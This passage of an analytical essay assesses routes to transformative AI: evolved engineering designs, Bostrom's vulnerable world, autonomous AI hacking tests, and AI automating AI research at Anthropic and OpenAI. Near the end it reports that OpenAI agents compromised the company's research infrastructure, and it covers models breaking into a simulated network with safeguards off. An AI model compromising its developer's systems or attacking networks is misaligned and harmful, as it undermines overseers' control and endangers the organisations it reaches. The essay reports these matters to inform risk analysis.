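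The two routes add much less to the chance of transformative AI in the next few years. Better algorithms have brought language models several orders of magnitude closer to 10^35 FLOP in effective compute, but most of those gains don't reduce the compute needed to simulate a neuron or a virtual forest. Developers' effective compute on these routes is therefore closer to the 5 × 10^27 FLOP that the largest data centre could perform in 100 days. If that grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with the world's supply of AI chips, it would take about 18 years to reach 10^35. A breakthrough in brain mapping could bring Neuromorph forward, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

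If either route succeeded, it could cause a point of no return. Creatures that had evolved by outcompeting one another would have goals that nobody chose, and their developers might understand them even less well than they understand language models. A working human brain simulation would be more familiar, and some people hope this would make it easier to align. It could also give a ruler thousands of copies of one loyal official. But both routes need enormous computing centres, and Neuromorph also needs industrial-scale brain scanning, so governments would probably have more warning of either than of a breakthrough inside an AI company.

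## Assessing engineering by large-scale simulation and other narrow systems

Skunkworks, the remaining programme on Kokotajlo's list, uses the extra computation to design things rather than to create a mind. Software generates many versions of a part or a machine, simulates how well each would work, keeps the best and varies them again. The result would be a narrow system, one that is good at a single kind of task. Even if such a system never transformed the economy, it might cause a point of no return by making one dangerous technology much easier to build.

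### NASA's evolved antenna

Kokotajlo's example is an antenna that NASA flew on its Space Technology 5 mission, which used three 25-kilogram satellites to study the Earth's magnetic field. Linden, Hornby and colleagues, who designed the antenna, represented each candidate as a short list of building instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" or "turn by this angle". Their software followed the instructions to build one arm, made three rotated copies to complete the antenna, simulated it and gave it a score:

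score = signal reflected back × shortfall in signal strength × number of directions below the minimum

Lower scores were better, so the software kept the low-scoring designs and varied them. According to a NASA release in SpaceNews, the software examined millions of designs, and 120 personal computers took about ten hours to produce the first antenna. If the computers tested two million designs in that time, each test took one computer about two seconds.

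NASA then changed the satellites' orbit. The new orbit required a signal straight upwards, which an antenna with four identical arms can't provide. The engineers switched to a single arm, rewrote the score and had a new prototype within a month. The new antenna flew in March 2006 and was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of conventional antennas from a contractor achieved 38% efficiency. Replacing one with an evolved antenna raised this to 80%, and replacing both raised it to 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the conventional one. This modest saving almost certainly leaves out the two years that NASA's scientists spent writing the software. People also had to choose the type of antenna for the search and notice when that type could no longer meet the requirements.

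### How to spend a trillionfold increase

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo imagines that engineers divide the extra computation like this:

10^12 = 10^6 (more computation per simulation) × 10^3 (variants) × 10^3 (generations)

Each problem therefore gets a million trial designs, no more than NASA examined 20 years ago. The big change is in the simulations, which could each use a million times more compute than engineers' usual ones.

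A million times more computation would make the cells in a typical three-dimensional simulation only about 32 times smaller in each direction. Such a simulation divides space into cells and time into steps. Making the cells *k* times smaller in each direction takes *k*³ times as many cells and usually *k* times as many steps, so the computation required grows by a factor of *k*⁴. Smaller cells would help with problems such as turbulent flow in a rocket engine, where small eddies matter, but many processes would still be too fine to simulate directly.

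Developers could already run a smaller version. The largest known AI data centre can perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, which would give each of a million designs about two months on a top AI chip. These chips are more than ten times slower at the precise arithmetic that many engineering programs need, but each design would still get the equivalent of several days at full speed. Companies use such machines for language models instead, presumably because they expect a better return.

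### Errors, prototypes and delays

Using smaller cells doesn't make a simulation accurate if its equations are wrong. Engineers have excellent equations for radio waves, so an antenna is close to an ideal case. Linden and colleagues recommend the method only where fast and accurate simulators exist. Scientists have nothing as reliable for predicting how a new drug will affect a patient.

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes a harmful mistake of this kind. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not contribute, and the explosion reached 15 megatons. A more detailed calculation based on the same assumption would have given the same wrong answer.

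A large search makes such errors worse because it favours designs whose performance the simulator overestimates. Suppose a million designs are equally good, and the simulator's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5%. The best-looking design will appear about 24% better than it is. To discover the overestimate, engineers have to build and test the design, as NASA did in a chamber that absorbs radio echoes.

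Building and testing also limit how much faster design can speed up a project:

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the project's time spent on design)

If design takes 30% of the time, a perfect and instant design tool makes the whole project only 1.4 times as fast. Kokotajlo was also unsure whether Skunkworks would be a big deal, but he thought it might help engineers design nanomachines, given the success of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

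### What protein prediction has achieved

AlphaFold 2 is a good test of how much a narrow scientific tool can change. A protein's shape helps determine what it does in the body, but finding one shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold can predict a shape in less than an hour, according to Rockefeller University's *AI could accelerate drug discovery. But only if we can trust it*. AlphaFold learned to do this from known structures and doesn't simulate the physics of folding.

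Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, measured how research on 570,000 well-documented proteins changed after July 2021, when researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures. About 8% of the proteins already had an experimentally determined structure and gained little from a prediction, so they served as the comparison group. Basic research on the other proteins rose by 15% to 40% relative to this group, although some of the difference may be research that moved from one group to the other.

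Laboratories continued to determine protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate, often starting from a prediction. Hill and Stein found no shift in early drug testing towards the newly predicted proteins over three years. That estimate is noisy, and drug companies keep many of their tests private.

Google DeepMind (2025) cites a more favourable analysis, in which researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more novel experimental structures. But Hill and Stein cite evidence that highly productive biologists were more likely to adopt it, so AlphaFold 2 may not have caused the whole difference. Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-design company that grew out of the AlphaFold work in 2021, announced $5 billion of new funding and positive preclinical results in November. Its first medicines had not yet reached clinical trials.

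These are substantial gains for science, and the medical benefits may come later. But although AlphaFold removed one of biology's slowest steps, research on the affected proteins grew by only tens of per cent. To match the industrial revolution, Skunkworks would have to remove most of the slow steps in many industries, including those in laboratories and factories.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

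Causing a disaster might take much less. Kokotajlo was more confident that Skunkworks would make it easier for small states and other groups to build weapons of mass destruction, and he linked this to Bostrom's paper.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because they required materials that are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long and could hardly have confiscated all the glass and metal. He concludes that people have so far avoided black balls by luck.

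Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world can't reliably solve problems that require global cooperation. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

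He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from ordinary materials |
| 2a | Powerful states have a strong incentive to cause it | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation |
| 2b | Many people have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up | Much more severe global warming |
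| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that accidentally destroys the planet |

The argument about Type 1 depends on large numbers:

expected attackers = number of people able to attack × share of them willing to

If one person in ten million is willing to use a technology for an attack, a technology that only 100 people can use will probably never have an attacker, while one that a billion people can use will have about 100 willing attackers. AI that replaces scarce expertise increases the number of people who are able to attack. Skunkworks itself might matter more for Bostrom's Type 2a vulnerabilities, in which powerful actors have incentives to use destructive technology, since states would have the best access to huge computers. One of his examples is technology that makes missile submarines easy to track, which could tempt a nuclear power to strike first.

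Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technology, making people's motives less varied, much more effective policing and global governance. He sees only limited promise in the first two. He calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use of biotechnology could kill billions, though critics sometimes take him to be calling for it worldwide now. A reply to one such critique, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, points out this condition. Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

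In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that inventions are not random draws from an urn. Each builds on earlier ones, so researchers could map where technologies lead and avoid the dangerous ones, the "black balls". But such a map would also help anyone looking for a weapon. Bostrom describes how the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, faced this problem. To persuade colleagues not to publish, he had to explain the danger, which spread the idea.

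Ćirković also argues that the share of people willing to destroy civilisation can change. Totalitarian rule may radicalise its victims, so a harsh surveillance state could create more of the people it is looking for. The main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which is weak evidence. Still, if surveillance halves the number of people able to attack but doubles the share of them who are willing, the number of potential attackers stays the same.

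### From disaster to a point of no return

A devastating attack is not automatically a point of no return in Kokotajlo's sense. It might destroy people's power to reduce AI risk, but it might also destroy the factories that make AI chips, leaving much less risk to reduce. The reaction to a smaller attack could be more dangerous. A frightened government might use permanent automated surveillance to stay in power, or a state with new weapons might overpower its rivals. Either could leave a small group in control of AI while the risk remained high.

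Computer attacks are a more direct route. A few companies could agree to hold back a dangerous model, but the agreement would fail if someone stole the model. AI that is good only at hacking could therefore end people's best chance of restraint without physically harming anyone. Narrow AI built for persuasion is also a danger, though the lasting effects of such tools have so far been small.

### Hacking a simulated company

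*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) reports results on the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. Both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April 2026, the institute had reported the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The new network had stronger security, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in.

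Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model hacked the network in all 12 of its runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computation. This result is consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore shows what a criminal might do with a stolen or unprotected model of this quality against a company that isn't paying attention.

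Real attacks have been less sophisticated. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). AI made these attacks faster and cheaper, but they exploited familiar weaknesses.

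This resembles a Type 1 vulnerability because more people can attack, but each attack does far less harm than Bostrom's threshold requires. Defenders can also fix software. Bostrom allows for vulnerabilities that close when protection becomes affordable, so a lot depends on how quickly hospitals and power companies install the fixes. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare.

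### Weaknesses in cryptography

Four days after the institute's announcement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps internet traffic private while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and were withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's newer standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

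Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the statement as a strong sign that cryptography in general is not about to collapse. Outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are without knowing which algorithms they affect. But the companies would have little reason to bring their own move forward by years if the findings were only of academic interest.

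The companies face a version of Szilard's problem. Other organisations now know there are weaknesses to find, and two laboratories found some independently, so a third may well do the same. Switching to new standards also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded and may later decrypt.

Replacements already exist, so the timing could have been worse. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, as long as it doesn't defeat the new methods too. But that same month, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described how Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no working system, and testing is meant to find such flaws before adoption.

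### Whether narrow systems are a separate route

AlphaFold is a narrow system, but the hacking and cryptography results came from general models. OpenAI didn't have to build a specialized hacking system to get a model that could break into the institute's network. The same model also controls robots, writes software and plays unfamiliar games.

General models could also do much of what people did for NASA's antenna, such as choosing what kind of design to search for and revising how designs are scored when requirements change. A simulator would give them automatic feedback, which they lack for most work outside mathematics and programming. Skunkworks is therefore more useful as a tool for general models than as an alternative to them. If language models stopped improving, Skunkworks would lose its most capable operators. An estimate of the chance of transformative AI should therefore add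 very little for Skunkworks as a separate route.

Narrow abilities deserve more attention in assessing a point of no return. A general model may become dangerous at one task while still poor at many others, so a forecast based on when AI can do every job could place the first serious danger years too late. Restricting the leading general models would hold back these abilities only until cheap models that anyone can download catch up, and the National Cyber Security Centre already lists cheap open models among the causes of the rise in cyber attacks.

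## Assessing AI that does AI research

A general model might master AI research while it is still poor at many other jobs. How much this matters depends on how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next.

### The loop in three stages

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages:

- Better AI supplies more research labour.
- More labour increases total research effort, which also depends on the computation available for experiments.
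- More research effort produces better AI.

Suppose a company's new model can repair most of the faults that interrupt training runs. The company's researchers then have more time for new ideas, so the company has in effect gained labour. But they can test those ideas only if chips are available to run the experiments. Even then, most of the ideas may fail because earlier researchers have already found the best ones.

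Companies also buy more chips every year, which speeds up progress even if AI does none of the research. To judge the loop separately, forecasters ask whether progress would accelerate if the amount of computation stayed fixed and only the software (algorithms, training methods and data) improved. If software quality doubles, a developer gets as much from its existing chips as it would previously have got from twice as many.

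### The condition for acceleration

Suppose AI does all the research, and that each doubling of software quality also doubles research effort, because the same chips can now do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Then:

time for the next doubling of software ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

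The numerator is how many times as much work the next doubling takes as the last one did. It is greater than 1 because ideas get harder to find. The denominator is how much faster the research now goes.

If *r* is 1, each doubling of software quality takes twice as much work as the one before, but research also goes twice as fast, so progress continues at a steady pace. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes only about 1.6 times as much work as the one before, so progress speeds up. If one doubling takes six months, the next two take 4.8 and 3.8 months. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.7 times as much work, so progress slows down and the same three doublings take 6, 8 and 11 months. Progress at fixed compute therefore accelerates only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software quality.

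An *r* above 1 would not last forever. With *r* at 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about 29 months, which is impossible. Software would approach some limit and *r* would fall, but progress could be very fast before then.

### Labour and experiments

The other brake is that experiments need computation. Economists use a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output, to describe this kind of dependence. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses one proposed by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

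research speed = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If labour, meaning how fast each researcher works, doubles and nothing else changes, research becomes about 46% faster. To double the speed of research on its own, labour must rise to about 3.5 times its earlier level.

If better software doubles the AI labour but experiment compute stays fixed, research speed rises by only 46%, so *r* has to be above 1.8, instead of 1, for research to accelerate. The true threshold is probably between the two, because better software also reduces the compute that some experiments need.

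In Greenblatt's formula, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. That may be wrong. A more general formula has an extra number, the elasticity of substitution, for how easily one input replaces the other. An elasticity of 1 gives a formula like Greenblatt's. If the elasticity is below 1, research speed has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. The table shows the effect when labour and experiment compute are equally important and experiment compute doesn't change:

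| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed with 10 times the labour | Research speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 times | No ceiling |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 16 times |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |

At ten times the labour, the first three rows are too close to tell apart with present measurements, but they have very different implications for a company with millions of AI researchers.

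The best evidence comes from Anthropic, whose progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. Davidson thinks this counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. But it doesn't test the view Davidson finds more plausible, that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace.

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many of the largest algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs. If so, compute could also be a bottleneck because a company that stopped adding chips might find few large gains, however many AI researchers it had.

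### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

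The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including all developers' models gives 1.4, and METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

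The evidence for a sustained acceleration also depends on Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, but it doesn't extend that figure to late 2025 because it thinks other factors contributed then. It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The measurements mostly concern tasks with clear answers, so they may reveal little about messier work.

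Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure and its analysis of several bottlenecks, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. But METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. The redacted evidence therefore adds some weight to METR's judgement but does not prove it.

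### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works out how much in three steps.

Effective compute grows through both better software and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If training compute still contributes one unit, doubling the total to four requires three units from software, so software must improve three times as fast as before. If software had contributed two-thirds of the earlier progress, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty in the measurement and in AI's share of the gain.

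Software progress in turn depends on labour and experiments. Cotra treats them as equally important and assumes that experiment compute has followed its earlier trend. Research speed then rises with the square root of labour, so labour must rise four- to ninefold for software to improve two to three times as fast.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before. AI therefore has to contribute more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the labour uplift may need to be about ten after several months at that pace.

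A tenfold uplift is more like fitting ten days of thinking, reading, meeting and coding into each day than giving each researcher ten assistants, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly defines a fourfold uplift as one where Anthropic would be equally happy with its present AI or with no AI and staff who did four hours' work in every hour.

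Cotra's logic is sound, but the squaring magnifies any error in the measurement. The table repeats the first two steps for several of METR's estimates of the pace. It assumes that AI causes 80% of the acceleration and that software used to contribute half of all progress:

| Pace of progress compared with before | Software speed-up due to AI | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (all developers' models) | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
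| 1.5 times (bottom of the confidence interval) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times (central estimate) | 2.4 times | 6 times |
| 2.8 times (top of the confidence interval) | 3.9 times | 15 times |

These figures leave out the extra labour needed as ideas get harder to find. Even so, the public evidence is compatible with anything from AI being a useful set of tools to AI almost completely transforming the work. Another way of measuring labour uplift would help a great deal.

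### How much faster researchers work

Code is the easiest output to count, but Anthropic says that its eightfold increase in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa estimates the gain by treating a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else:

labour uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. This estimate hardly changes if code and other work are better or worse substitutes. If they are poor substitutes, AI must have sped up coding enormously to produce this much code, and researchers now have more time for other work. If they are good substitutes, researchers must have moved more of their time into coding, so AI has sped up each hour of coding by less.

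However, AI-written code may be longer than it needs to be, and people may ask for programs they would not have bothered to write themselves. In an early 2025 trial, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for completed work. Correcting for a factor of 1.8 lowers Kwa's estimate to about two. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5, not counting any help with tasks other than coding. That estimate is for the spring, before Anthropic's latest models, but it is still far below ten.

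Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls on the company's internal chat, where they used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their work. The reported uplift reached 12 in October, close to Cotra's result, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In the 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools are much better now, but the speedup is still hard to judge. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR (2026) also found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

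### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli (2026, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt that AI labour explains most of the acceleration.

One objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute, the computation used to try out ideas. Tadepalli calculates from Greenblatt's model that doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Anthropic also had good reason to increase it, since more productive researchers can make better use of additional experiments. Tadepalli therefore expects experiment compute to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI labour does.

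This is a serious gap in the public case. But if Anthropic moved chips to experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI also indirectly caused that part of the gain. The company has only so many chips it can move from other uses to experiments, so an acceleration that came mainly from this source would tend to fade, while one that came from AI labour could build on itself.

Tadepalli's other main objection is to the size of the uplift. In an earlier article, Tadepalli used a sevenfold uplift to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. But a company with that uplift should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers rather than give up its best AI. This figure assumes that making everyone twice as fast is worth as much as having four times as many people. A sevenfold speed-up is then worth 49 times as many people, so the company could keep one researcher in 49 and do as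 well as it would with its full staff and no AI. By similar reasoning, it should be willing to lose 91% of its experiment compute. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computation or headcount they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of the computation or 40% of the headcount. Tadepalli calculates that either answer implies an uplift of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

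This question is better than asking people for a multiple, because it makes them consider what they would lose. However, it compares the latest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. If GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in late 2025, already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the full uplift would be about twofold. The answers also come from OpenAI, and Anthropic's internal models may be more useful. Tadepalli thinks the true effect was larger than the survey implies, but not by much.

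Google DeepMind's recent progress also suggests that success does not currently depend mainly on having the best AI model for doing research. Tadepalli had thought DeepMind was out of the race because OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models to do their research, but DeepMind's latest Gemini models then did very well on benchmarks. DeepMind may still be behind in models it has not released.

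Whether Tadepalli's account is enough depends on which of METR's figures is right. An uplift of 1.3 and a doubling of experiment compute would together make progress about 1.4 times as fast. That matches the result for all developers' models, so no large uplift would be needed to explain it. If the true figure is 1.9, these two factors leave more than half of the acceleration unexplained. The labour uplift at Anthropic could then plausibly be anywhere from two to seven, but ten looks too high unless the redacted evidence is unusually strong.

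### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as one workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day.

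If an hour of an agent's time were worth an hour of a researcher's, OpenAI would have had about four times the labour of its staff alone. By the rule behind Tadepalli's 98%, this would correspond to about a twofold labour uplift. The comparison is very rough, because an agent can spend an hour pursuing a mistake or do in minutes what would take a person all day.

The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its compute had also grown a great deal. Tadepalli raises the same difficulty about Anthropic. Several teams also used to hold regular sessions to help researchers with broken experiments, and attendance fell so far that one team stopped holding them. This is a smaller piece of evidence, but it is harder to attribute to extra chips.

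Agents still depend on people for direction. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. The company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

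*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in November. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

This unevenness limits the overall speed-up. If AI makes 80% of a researcher's work ten times as fast and doesn't help with the rest, the whole job goes only about 3.6 times as fast. The remaining fifth then takes up more than 70% of the researcher's time. A modest improvement in planning or judgement could therefore add much more than further progress on the tasks that agents already do well. Labour uplift might rise slowly for some time and then jump when models learn to do the last few tasks.

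### Automation soon and runaway progress

The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI bears on whether AI will soon do all of the research at an AI company, and on whether progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. The first could happen without the second.

Davidson thinks METR's report is strong evidence for early automation, because AI is already helping more and improving faster than Davidson expected. The report is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, and its strength varies across the three stages of the loop. It suggests that better AI supplies much more labour than Davidson had thought, since labour grew quickly while capability rose by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress. It is only slight evidence that labour can replace experiments, and slightly stronger evidence that research effort still produces large improvements.

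Doubting one stage can strengthen the case for another. If AI contributed little labour, Anthropic's researchers must have got much better results from ordinary amounts of effort, which would mean ideas are easier to find than people thought. Davidson allows one other explanation, that hiring or experiment compute also grew unusually fast. Tadepalli's argument about experiment compute therefore matters for both conclusions.

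Naam argued in September 2026, before METR's report, that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. One way to make such a claim precise is to let *k* be the strength of the loop, so that a 10% improvement in AI leads, through the extra research it makes possible, to a further improvement of *k* × 10%. If the other inputs keep growing steadily:

pace of progress with the loop = pace without it ÷ (1 − *k*)

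A loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak to cause runaway progress has a *k* of 0.1 to 0.2 and speeds up progress by 11% to 25%. When *k* reaches 1, the formula breaks down and progress runs away.

METR's estimates suggest a somewhat stronger loop. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, the estimate of 1.4 for all developers' models implies a *k* of about 0.24, and the central estimate of 1.9 implies about 0.42. The loop would then be about 2.4 to 4 times too weak. This assumes the new pace has settled, but it may not have after only a year. A burst of gains from newly useful coding tools would make the loop look stronger than it is.

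So Naam's conclusion that the loop cannot yet sustain itself fits the evidence from Anthropic, even if the shortfall is smaller. But *k* should rise as AI takes over more of the work, because people are no longer a fixed part of the process. At full automation in Greenblatt's model, *k* becomes 0.55 × *r*, and progress accelerates at fixed compute only if *r* is above 1.8. Today's weak loop is therefore poor evidence about a fully automated one. Nobody outside the companies has the data to estimate *r* well, and past human research may be a poor guide to it.

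Automating AI research could have a very large effect even without a runaway. Suppose full automation makes software improve five times as fast and the acceleration stops there. Effective compute would then grow by about three orders of magnitude a year instead of one. The remaining gap to 10^35 FLOP is roughly three to six orders of magnitude, so developers would close it in one to two years instead of three to six, if they could keep up the pace as ideas became harder to find.

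Even that would not settle whether the result transforms the world. Tadepalli points out that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, and that AI may still need data from other fields to match the best experts in them.

### Control over private research

Much of this research is hidden inside a few companies, so the clearest public warning sign is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition, and Cotra thinks it already has.

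The company's own reports show how hard such a threshold is to apply. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

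A threshold for AI's contribution can also miss most of an acceleration. Kwa calculates that if experiment compute grew eightfold over two years while labour uplift rose to 3.5, research would go about five times as fast. AI's own contribution would have only just reached a factor of two. The total pace matters for the risk of losing control because it determines how much time people have to test each new model.

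Competition makes it hard for a company to slow down alone. In September, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that he did so during METR's assessment, which found that his own company was speeding up. A company that starts six months ahead of a rival and moves twice as fast will be eighteen months ahead after a year, measured at the rival's rate of progress. A longer lead could give it time to solve the alignment problem, but could also make it easier for a few people to seize power. DeepMind's recovery suggests that neither effect is very strong yet.

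Automated research could also help with safety, because an AI that can do AI research can study alignment. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for building an automated researcher, but admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Alignment research may benefit less from automation than capability research, since it is harder to check automatically whether a model's goals are right than whether its code works.

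OpenAI showed this summer that a company can still interrupt the loop in which AI helps build better AI. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it moved work on its Astra model to more secure systems in August, the computation used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers made up for about 85% of the reduction by using more computation on other models. Slowing automated research would therefore require limiting the total computation available for it, not just the use of one dangerous model.

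## Testing the routes against the case for long timelines

Someone can accept everything AI did in 2026 and still expect the transformation to take decades. The philosopher Dan Williams calls this responsible scepticism in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). Responsible sceptics doubt that AI will soon take over and dramatically speed up AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far better than the best people at virtually everything, and that such systems will transform the world soon after they arrive. But they don't dismiss present systems as fancy autocomplete, predict that progress is about to stop, or believe that human abilities depend on something no machine could copy. Williams leans towards responsible scepticism but thinks none of the arguments for it is decisive.

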